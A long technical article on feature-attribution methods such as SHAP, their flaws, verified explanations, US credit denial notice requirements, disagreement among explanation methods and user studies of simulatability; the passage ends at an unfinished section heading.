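The feature that determines the output gets a score of 0, while the feature that has no effect on it gets ¼. Sampling error cannot be the cause, because the calculation is exact. The simplifying assumption that features are independent cannot be the cause either, because they are independent here.

Adding 4 to every output leaves the scores unchanged and lets us treat the outputs as interest rates. Suppose a bank charges 5 percent interest to every borrower in a fixed-rate scheme. Outside the scheme, existing customers pay 3.5 percent and new customers pay 5.5 percent. For a new customer in the scheme, SHAP would attribute nothing to the scheme and a quarter of a percentage point to being new, even though new and existing customers in the scheme pay the same rate.

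The size of the misleading score is arbitrary. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces −½ with $1 - 6\alpha$ and 3/2 with $1 + 2\alpha$. The score of $x_1$ is then always 0, and the score of $x_2$ is $\alpha$, which can be any nonzero number. The 2026 paper adds a three-feature classifier and a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, so the problem isn't confined to models with sudden jumps.

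Comparing the input with a fixed baseline does not remove the problem either. In a 2024 example, Létoffé and colleagues use a model that returns 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and $2x_2$ otherwise. For the input (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 1, although $x_1$ alone again determines the output.

### What SHAP's score does measure

The natural reply is that SHAP scores measure something different, which is how each value moves the expected output away from the average under a chosen distribution of inputs. In the loan example, the average rate over all four kinds of borrower is 4.75 percent. Being in the scheme raises the expected rate from 4.75 to 5 percent when nothing else is known, but lowers it from 5.25 to 5 percent for a borrower already known to be new. The two effects cancel, so the score of zero is correct. The positive score for being new is also correct, because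 new customers pay more than existing ones on average.

Nothing Lundberg and Lee prove about SHAP rules out such a result. Their theorem implies that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average, as they do here (0 + ¼ = 1 − ¾), but not that a feature with a score of zero played no part in the output. Two papers on what Shapley values measure, one by Chen, Janizek and colleagues and one by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, support this reading in general terms, though both appeared before the counterexample.

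Létoffé and colleagues quote another kind of defence, from recent work by He and Shaposhnik, who acknowledge that studies have found limitations in SHAP but point to its wide use, to discoveries published in leading journals, and to more than 34,000 citations of the original paper by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. That is right about the citations, but a discovery that later experiments confirmed would be better evidence that the scores can be useful, even if it did not show that any particular score was correct. Other researchers recommend asking experts in the field to check SHAP's results, but Létoffé and colleagues consider such checks error-prone for complex models.

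The reply is a stronger defence of the calculation than of how people use it. A borrower who sees a zero next to "fixed-rate scheme" will probably conclude that the scheme did not matter. Létoffé and colleagues cite earlier work on Shapley values in machine learning that also interprets a zero as no contribution. The counterexample shows that this interpretation is unsafe even when the scores are exact.

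Less is known about how often SHAP scores are misleading. Létoffé and colleagues have shown that misleading scores can occur in arbitrarily many models, but they built their examples to produce such scores. Measuring the frequency in practice would require exact SHAP scores for realistic models, and computing these scores is feasible only for very simple models.

### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula and change the quantity that it divides. Instead of the expected output, they use

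$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the features in } S \text{ guarantee the output} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the value is 0 when neither feature is known, 1 when only $x_1$ is known, 0 when only $x_2$ is known, and 1 when both are known. In either order, revealing $x_1$ raises the value from 0 to 1 and revealing $x_2$ changes nothing. The corrected scores are therefore 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. They prove that, in general, a feature scores zero exactly when it belongs to no sufficient reason.

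The correction discards the direction and size of each feature's effect on the output, because the corrected scores are never negative and always add up to 1. The borrower would learn that the scheme determined the rate, but not that the rate was a quarter of a point above the average.

The corrected scores can also be much harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for certain classifiers that have fast algorithms for ordinary SHAP scores, so an efficient method for every case is unlikely to exist. They also tried a milder change that keeps the averages but replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the original prediction and 0 otherwise. In the worked example, this gives ½ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. They tested it on six small decision trees for which ordinary SHAP had ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 4 to 15 of the 16 or 24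 possible inputs. The modified version never did, although they accept that it can still mislead for models with only two possible outputs.

For complex models, the tool nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores from a sample of inputs. It counts a set of features as sufficient if no input in the sample contradicts it. This makes the calculation fast, but the result is no longer a guarantee about the model. If only one applicant in the sample earns exactly £30,127, that income counts as sufficient for the refusal because no other applicant in the sample shares it. Users can reduce this problem by treating similar values as equal, but they then have to decide how close the values must be.

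Létoffé and colleagues compared the five most important features according to nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the list. The average overlap was 0.84 on one data set, about 0.7 on another, and below 0.55 on the rest, including 0 for images of handwritten digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools is therefore too strong. Low overlap also does not by itself show that SHAP is wrong, because one would expect it from two scores that measure different things.

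### What a guarantee costs

How hard it is to find a sufficient reason depends on the type of model. Marques-Silva lists fast algorithms for several types, including decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. These algorithms are useful even for models that people can read, since the path through a decision tree may include conditions that made no difference to the output. For random forests and boosted trees, finding a sufficient reason is hard in theory, but solvers can usually do it. Medium-sized and large neural networks have been a challenge since researchers first tried to find sufficient reasons for them in 2019.

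Exact explanations can also be too long for people to understand, as Marques-Silva accepts. An applicant might make sense of four conditions, but nine, the average for German credit, are a lot to take in. Marques-Silva describes probabilistic versions that are shorter because they allow the output to change in a small share of cases. These versions are closer to Anchors, but have stronger guarantees about how large that share is.

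To handle neural networks, researchers have restricted the check to nearby inputs. The features outside the explanation may then change by at most a chosen amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\forall x:\ \big(x_S = v_S \ \text{ and } \ |x_i - v_i| \leq \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } i \notin S\big) \rightarrow f(x) = f(v)$$

This excludes many unrealistic inputs and lets researchers use existing verifiers, which were built to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's output.

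Even so, a single check can take exponentially long in the worst case. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban write in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) that minimal explanations of this kind are difficult to compute beyond small networks with tens of non-linear activations (the units that make a network more than a linear function). For larger networks, verifiers have to stop at a time limit. The usual procedure then keeps the unresolved feature in the explanation, as if it had been shown to matter, so the explanation partly reflects how much time was allowed. For a network with about 230,000 activations, the resulting explanation covered much of a picture of a handwritten digit.

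De Palma and colleagues propose labelling the unresolved features separately. In an example with nine features, the usual procedure returned features 6, 7 and 9, but the verifier had found a counterexample only for feature 6 and had run out of time on the other two. The new procedure marked feature 7 as unknown and let it vary in later checks. Those checks therefore covered more inputs, and the verifier found counterexamples for features 8 and 9. The new explanation has four features instead of three, but it separates the three shown to matter from the one still unresolved. For the handwritten digit, the pixels with counterexamples covered only a small part of the image and pointed to a recognisable change in the digit's shape.

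*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds on a network's output and uses them to discard irrelevant features without having to choose an order in which to test them. On medium-sized and large networks, its explanations were shorter and faster to compute than those of an earlier method, VERIX+. They may still contain more features than necessary, so the paper also estimates how far each explanation could be from a minimal one.

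Checking only nearby inputs can leave the reason for a decision out of the explanation, even with a faster verifier. Suppose an applicant's income is so far below the bank's threshold that no change within $\varepsilon$ would reverse the refusal. The output is then guaranteed without fixing any features, so the minimal explanation is empty. Gradients fail in the same way when the gradient for income is zero even though income is the reason for the refusal. A larger $\varepsilon$ would bring income back into the explanation, but it would usually make the check slower and include more applicants who could not exist.

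## Credit denial notices: giving reasons when methods and tests disagree

When a US lender refuses a loan, it has to tell the applicant why, even if it cannot prove that the explanation describes its model correctly. The lender needs an explanation method, a way to shorten the method's output to a few reasons, and a test of whether those reasons are accurate, but researchers disagree about all three.

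### What the law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. Congress amended it in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, partly on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The act gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, and entitles every refused applicant to a statement of reasons (govinfo). The statement must contain the specific reasons for the refusal (OpenJurist). Lenders call the letter that gives these reasons an adverse action notice.

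Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for a denial. America's Credit Unions, a trade association, reminds its members in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* that a lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. Vague reasons can also lead to disputes. In a case on Justia, a legal database, the car-loan company GMAC told an applicant that his "credit references are insufficient". He argued that the actual grounds were his short credit history and the size of the loan compared with his existing debts, and that the letter disclosed neither.

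*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the regulation, says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored. It may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose relevance is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. The CFPB sets no number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. Lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

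The law therefore requires accuracy without prescribing a method. The CFPB gives two examples of acceptable methods for scorecards, which award points for each factor. A lender can compare the applicant's points with the averages for applicants who only just passed, or with the averages for all applicants, and name the factors with the largest shortfalls. Even these two methods can disagree, as in this invented example:

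| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Credit history | 10 | 25 | 30 |

Compared with those who just passed, the applicant is 10 points short on income and 15 on credit history, so credit history comes first. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 25 points short on income and 20 on credit history, so income comes first.

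The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to credit decisions based on complex algorithms. A second circular, in 2023, covered the use of sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the bureau did not question the content of the guidance.

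The duty to give reasons has not changed. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official interpretation. A final rule of April 2026 removed the "effects test", which allowed discrimination to be established from unequal outcomes, but left the notice requirements in place. Regulators are still paying attention to the data behind refusals. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices.

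### From scores to a short list

An attribution method scores every column of data the model receives, and one question on a form can produce several columns. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, combine the scores for such columns in a study of 39,239 Lending Club loans. Home ownership, for example, becomes four columns (mortgage, own, rent and other), and they add the four SHAP scores together before ranking the features. To write a notice, a lender would then drop the factors that helped the applicant, keep the few with the largest scores, and match each to a standard phrase.

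How the lender groups the columns can decide which reasons the applicant sees:

| Column | Score towards refusal | Reason on the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | Income |
| Share of credit limit in use | 0.45 | Credit utilisation |
| Age of oldest account | 0.35 | Credit history |
| Number of past accounts | 0.20 | Credit history |
| Years at current address | −0.10 | None, because it helped |

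If the lender ranks single columns, a notice with two reasons lists income and credit utilisation. If the lender first adds up the columns for each reason, credit history ranks first with a total of 0.55 and utilisation drops off the notice.

A lender can also group the features before it calculates scores, and the results may differ. Suppose a penalty of 3 applies only when three features are all adverse, and two of them belong to credit history. SHAP-style scoring gives each feature 1, so credit history gets 2 in total. If credit history counts as a single factor from the start, it shares the penalty equally with the third feature and gets 1.5.

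Language models can help word the notices. Geng and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models almost always kept the correct top features when the prompt included the ranking, but when they had to infer the ranking, it generally matched the reference poorly. These models are no longer current, but the results don't support letting a language model choose the reasons for a denial. Geng and colleagues also caution that SHAP scores alone do not make a notice legally sufficient.

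### When explanation methods disagree

A lender that runs a second explanation method may get different reasons. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees compared which features ranked highest, their order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. All but one considered the raw scores of different methods not directly comparable.

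Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. As an illustration, suppose two methods rank the same five factors, with a plus for those that pushed towards refusal:

- Method A: income (+), debt (+), credit history (+), utilisation (+), residence (+)
- Method B: income (+), debt (−), utilisation (+), residence (+), credit history (+)

| Measure | What it records | Result |
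|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top four that both methods select | 3/4 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 2/4 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both select with the same sign | 2/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/4 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over all five | 0.7 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 8/10 |

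Whether debt counts for or against the applicant matters more for a notice than most of these numbers suggest. Method A makes debt a principal reason for the refusal, while method B counts it in the applicant's favour.

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. It used criminal-risk records with seven features (COMPAS), German credit applications with twenty, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, perhaps because more features allow more possible rankings. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1.

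The methods sometimes agreed. On photographs divided into regions, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. On the COMPAS data, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but gradients disagreed strongly with the last two methods. This is probably because SmoothGrad averages gradients, whereas gradient × input multiplies them by the input and Integrated Gradients multiplies them by the input's distance from a baseline. Agreement between similar methods is therefore weak evidence that either is faithful, and different methods can disagree without either being wrong.

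In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose SHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient × input in 7 percent. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and about another third concerned how well the explanation fitted their intuition, a criterion that favours plausibility over faithfulness.

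Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five described no way to resolve the disagreements, and two proposed a measure of faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86 percent used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, but that is only 12 of 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more often. A lender would then not have to choose between conflicting lists of reasons, but the methods could still agree on the wrong reasons.

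### Three tests, three winners

Measuring faithfulness, as two of the fourteen suggested, leads to another disagreement. To prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict, Shanklin and colleagues construct a small model with four features. In lending terms, suppose an applicant has a low income, high debt, a short credit history and many recent credit inquiries, and the model gives the refusal a score of 20. Replacing one factor at a time with an approved applicant's value lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Three explanations each name two reasons:

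| Reasons named | Score with only these left adverse | Score after replacing these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | 1 | 6 | 19 | 14 |
| Debt and credit history | 7 | 5 | **13** | 15 |
| Credit history and inquiries | 6 | 1 | 14 | **19** |

The second explanation scores best on sufficiency, the third on comprehensiveness and the first on infidelity. The first gets a perfect 0 on infidelity, compared with 25.5 and 28 for the others, because its scores are exactly 12, 3, 2 and 1 and the test replaces one factor at a time. Greater precision would not resolve the disagreement, since all the calculations are exact.

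Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices, which they combine in one formula:

$$\text{Faith}_\Sigma(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ is the application and $s$ is the model's score for the refusal. The tester chooses which altered applications $\omega$ to compare with the original (through the distribution $\nu$), what counts in the explanation's favour ($\ell$), and how to combine the results ($\mathcal{A}$).

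| Test | What to compare | What counts in the explanation's favour | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Randomly altered applications | Its scores predict the change in output | Average |
| Comprehensiveness | The application without the named factors | The refusal score falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | The application with only the named factors | The refusal score stays high | One comparison |
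| Faithfulness correlation | Applications with random groups of factors replaced | Groups with higher total scores cause larger falls | Correlation |

They fit eight published tests into this scheme, though not ROAR, which changes the model itself. They conclude that the tests share a general idea of faithfulness but rest on different interpretations of what an explanation means. A notice that names income and debt could mean that the refusal depended on them or that they were enough to cause it. Someone has to decide which meaning applies before testing the notice. Even then, ordinary measurement problems remain, such as the unfamiliar inputs created by deleting features.

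### A bank's procedure under the same scheme

Shanklin and colleagues apply the scheme to a procedure that Nair and other researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. The procedure groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors and compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Baseline Shapley (B-Shap) to divide the difference between their scores among the factors. The factors with the largest contributions become the principal reasons.

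Nair and colleagues did not present this as a test of faithfulness, but it implies one. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, choosing the factors with the largest B-Shap contributions is the same as maximising a correlation. The procedure in effect compares the application with versions in which a random group of factors takes the reference values. A notice scores well if the refusal score falls further when the group includes more of the factors it names. Each group $D$ of the $m$ factors counts in proportion to

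$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}$$

With four factors, a group of one or three counts twice as much as a group of two.

The law firmly settles only a few points. The reasons must describe factors that the model scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. Shanklin and colleagues base the choice of reference profile on the purpose of the notice, which is to explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it and to help the applicant see where the application fell short. This favours a profile close to the approval threshold. Nair and colleagues allow such a profile, but their illustration uses a strong one, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues' argument is reasonable, but the regulation does not require a profile near the threshold, since the CFPB also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants.

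How to treat factors that act together remains an open question. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to the refusal score only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | B-Shap contribution | Fall in score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 2 | 4 |
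| Utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries but not utilisation. Suppose the model refuses applicants who are more than 6 points above the reference, and this applicant is 9.5 points above it. Correcting the utilisation alone would bring the total down to 5.5 and reverse the refusal, while correcting either of the listed factors alone would not. If the utilisation figure was wrong in the bank's records, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

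Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not always work. If the penalty of 4 applied when either factor was adverse, improving only one when both are adverse would not remove the penalty, so this method would assign each factor 0. B-Shap would still assign each factor 2. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule for such cases. They also leave for future work the bank's choices about what counts as agreement and how to combine comparisons.

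A new Colorado law may help with errors that a notice fails to reveal. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January banks must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes. The applicant could then find the wrong utilisation figure even if the notice didn't name it, but would still have to recognise that it mattered.

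### Would a higher income change the decision?

Refused applicants often want to know whether a particular change would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot answer this reliably without further knowledge of the model. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. It must be complete, so that its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a baseline $\mu$:

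$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

It must also be linear. If the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score must depend only on its own function.

The theorem concerns how the output changes when one feature moves by at most $\delta$ from the applicant's value. It takes any two possible behaviours, such as "the approval score rises with income" and "it falls with income", and makes two assumptions:

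1. The feature can take values outside that range, and the baseline includes some of them. One training example with a suitably different income is enough.
2. The possible models include ones that show either behaviour within the range and follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size generally satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, any rule for telling the two behaviours apart from the attribution scores obeys

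$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognising the second. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. Flipping a coin gives ½ for both, which already reaches this limit.

A model that uses only income is enough to see why. The applicant earns £30,000, the baseline is one approved customer who earns £60,000, and the table gives two possible models' approval scores:

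| Income | £25,000 | £30,000 | £35,000 | £60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A complete method must give income a score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 in both cases. Yet earning £5,000 more would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. The score can also change while the model's behaviour near the applicant stays the same. If model A gave the £60,000 customer 0.1 instead of 0.6, the score for income would become +0.3, but a small rise in income would still help the applicant just as much. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a model can combine any behaviour near the applicant with any attribution score, because its behaviour far from the applicant can be chosen to produce that score.

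A lender is unlikely to want model B. If the lender restricts its model so that more income never lowers the approval score, the second assumption fails and everyone knows the direction of income's effect in advance. The applicant still would not know whether £5,000 was enough.

The theorem describes the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight data sets, including one of credit applications. They trained ten neural networks on each and changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were almost always close to random guessing, both at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and at detecting whether a feature mattered locally. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

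The results for direction partly reflect how the researchers read the scores. They predicted that raising a feature would raise the output if the feature's score exceeded a threshold. In a linear model where more income helps, SHAP gives a below-average income a negative score, so this rule would tend to get the direction wrong. The same problem may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no value lies below the minimum. Someone who interpreted the scores more carefully could do better with simple models. The theorem avoids this problem because it covers every way of reading the scores.

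For a linear model, a reader who knows the baseline can still use an attribution to work out the direction and size of a change. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, but few applicants want to know the effect of earning one more pound. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. If there is a limit to how steeply the output can change, each run reduces the chance of missing an important effect. Checking whether a 5 percent change in ten features can move the output by more than 1 percent takes about 20,000 runs for over 90 percent sensitivity, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

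The bank can check the effect of one specific change, as in Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals, by running the model once. It could test an income of £35,000 and report the result. The official interpretation does not require this, and an applicant whose notice lists "income" cannot run the same check without access to the model.

### Accurate models with different reasons

A lender could also have trained an equally accurate model that might have given different reasons. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a simple formula with four independent features and trained several types of model on them, all with low error. Recent inquiries had the largest average SHAP value in every model. Utilisation ranked above late payments in the true formula and in a random forest (24.0 against 22.4), but below them in a convolutional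 network (22.6 against 25.4).

Those differences are modest, but correlated features can cause larger ones. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a model that uses both income and debt-to-income ratio. When the model is trained 20 times, changing only the random seed, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the rest. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public data sets.

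They also prove that, with such features, no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable across training runs and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Suppose one model relies more on income and another, equally good, relies more on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking must order these two features differently for each model, while a stable one must keep the same order. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked, which makes it incomplete. The proof has been checked by computer in the language Lean.

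The theorem concerns a feature's importance across a whole model, while a notice concerns one applicant, but the same conflict arises whenever two models rank that applicant's factors differently. A notice based on either model can be accurate, since the law concerns the model that made the decision. But whether the notice tells the applicant that income or debt was the problem may depend on the random seed used in training.

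Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties. But if only one of those models assessed the applicant, the average may not describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The lender could avoid this by basing the decision on the average output of all the models, because the average of their SHAP scores would then be the SHAP explanation of the system that made the decision.

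## Studies with people: do explanations help anyone predict the model?

An accurate explanation is of little use to someone who learns nothing from it. Researchers can test whether people learn from an explanation by measuring simulatability, which is how well a person predicts a model's outputs. For example, if an explanation has taught a loan officer how the bank's model works, the officer should get better at predicting which new applications the model will refuse.

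Such experiments are easy to get wrong, because participants can predict the model's output without understanding the model. LIME displays the model's predicted probability next to its feature scores, so anyone who sees the explanation of a case can read off the answer. Participants can also solve the task themselves and assume the model got it right, as a decent model usually does. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to prevent both.

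### Predicting the model before and after an explanation

They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and trained two neural networks. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In each test, a participant saw one type of explanation:

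| Explanation | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| LIME | Five features with their weights, and the predicted output |
| Anchors | A rule under which the output would probably stay the same |
| Prototype | The most similar stored case, with up to six feature scores |
| Decision boundary | A series of small edits that ends in a different output |
| Composite | All four combined |

The prototype explanations come from a network that classifies each case by comparing it with stored cases, so they explain that network's predictions. The other methods explain an existing model.

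The forward test has four steps:

1. Study 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. Predict the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back at the examples.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. Predict the outputs for the same new cases again.

In the counterfactual test, participants see a case and the model's output, and predict the output for an edited version of that case. They then answer again with an explanation of the original output. The gain in both tests is the change in the percentage of correct predictions. Hase and Bansal picked cases so that the model was wrong half the time, and edits so that the output changed half the time. Someone who solved the task instead of predicting the model, or always answered "no change", would score about 50 percent.

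The participants made 2,166 predictions in all. Without explanations, they were right 62.7 percent of the time on reviews and 70.7 percent on the income data. The table gives the gains in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The first two columns of figures combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
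|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | **11.3 ± 8.8** | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two gains in bold are statistically significant, and neither would remain so after a standard correction for the ten comparisons in each half of the table. The correction would require a p-value below 0.005, and theirs were 0.014 and 0.032. The other results don't show that the explanations failed, because about four people took each combination of explanation and data, which left the intervals wide. For example, the composite explanations could have done anything from lowering accuracy on reviews by 7 points to raising it by 15.

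One of the failures shows that an explanation may lack information a reader needs to predict the model's output. The model had classified a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchors gave the word "bittersweet" as its rule. In the edited review, that word and others were replaced, and the output changed to negative. The rule covers only texts that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help participants predict the output for the edited review. Across all the explanation types, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were right.

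Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite explanations got the highest ratings on both kinds of data, although neither clearly helped on reviews and the composite had almost no effect on the income data. Hase and Bansal checked whether people who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict the output correctly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points on the income data. A modest link is still possible, but ratings were not a reliable sign that an explanation had helped.

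### The same question with images

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that Hase and Bansal's participants always made predictions without explanations first, so practice could account for some of the gains. They gave each participant only one condition. People studied five images with the network's outputs, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its outputs for seven new images without any maps. They did this three times. The usefulness of a method is the ratio

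$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied with explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people who studied without them}}$$

A score of 1 means that the maps made no difference. One control group saw maps made without the network, which highlighted eye-catching parts of the image, in case any picture made people pay more attention.

The experiment had 1,150 online participants and three tasks. The first network classified huskies and wolves but relied on the background, as in the original LIME experiment. The second distinguished two families of leaves that most people cannot tell apart, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Scores in bold are significantly better than the scores from studying without explanations.

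| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradients | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Heat maps can help people predict a model's output. By the last session, people who had studied GradCAM maps correctly predicted the husky and wolf classifier's output 84 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for those without maps. No method helped people make predictions on the foxes.

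Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which part of an image matters to the network, but not what about that part matters. Snow behind a dog is obvious once a map highlights it. But if the map highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour mattered, and the two fox species in the task have similar ears. In support, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Their suggestion is plausible, but the evidence comes from three tasks, and the fox task used a single pair of ImageNet classes.

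They also compared usefulness with scores on a deletion test and found at most a weak relation, possibly a negative one. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful, so a developer cannot assume that a better score will make an explanation more helpful. These results don't show that faithfulness is unimportant to readers, because deletion tests are themselves a doubtful measure of it.

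### Useful but false, faithful but useless

Simulatability cannot replace a test of faithfulness either. In the earlier example where income and postcode coincide, a loan officer who reads "refused because of the postcode" would predict every decision correctly in a forward test, even though the model ignores postcodes.

A counterfactual test could expose the mistake if researchers asked about a low-income applicant who moved to another district. It is therefore the better check on faithfulness, but only for the edits researchers think to include.

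Colin and colleagues point out that a list of all the network's parameters would be a completely faithful explanation, but nobody could use it. A low score in a study with people can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is right but too hard to follow, or that the participants already knew what it told them.

### Following the AI's advice, right or wrong

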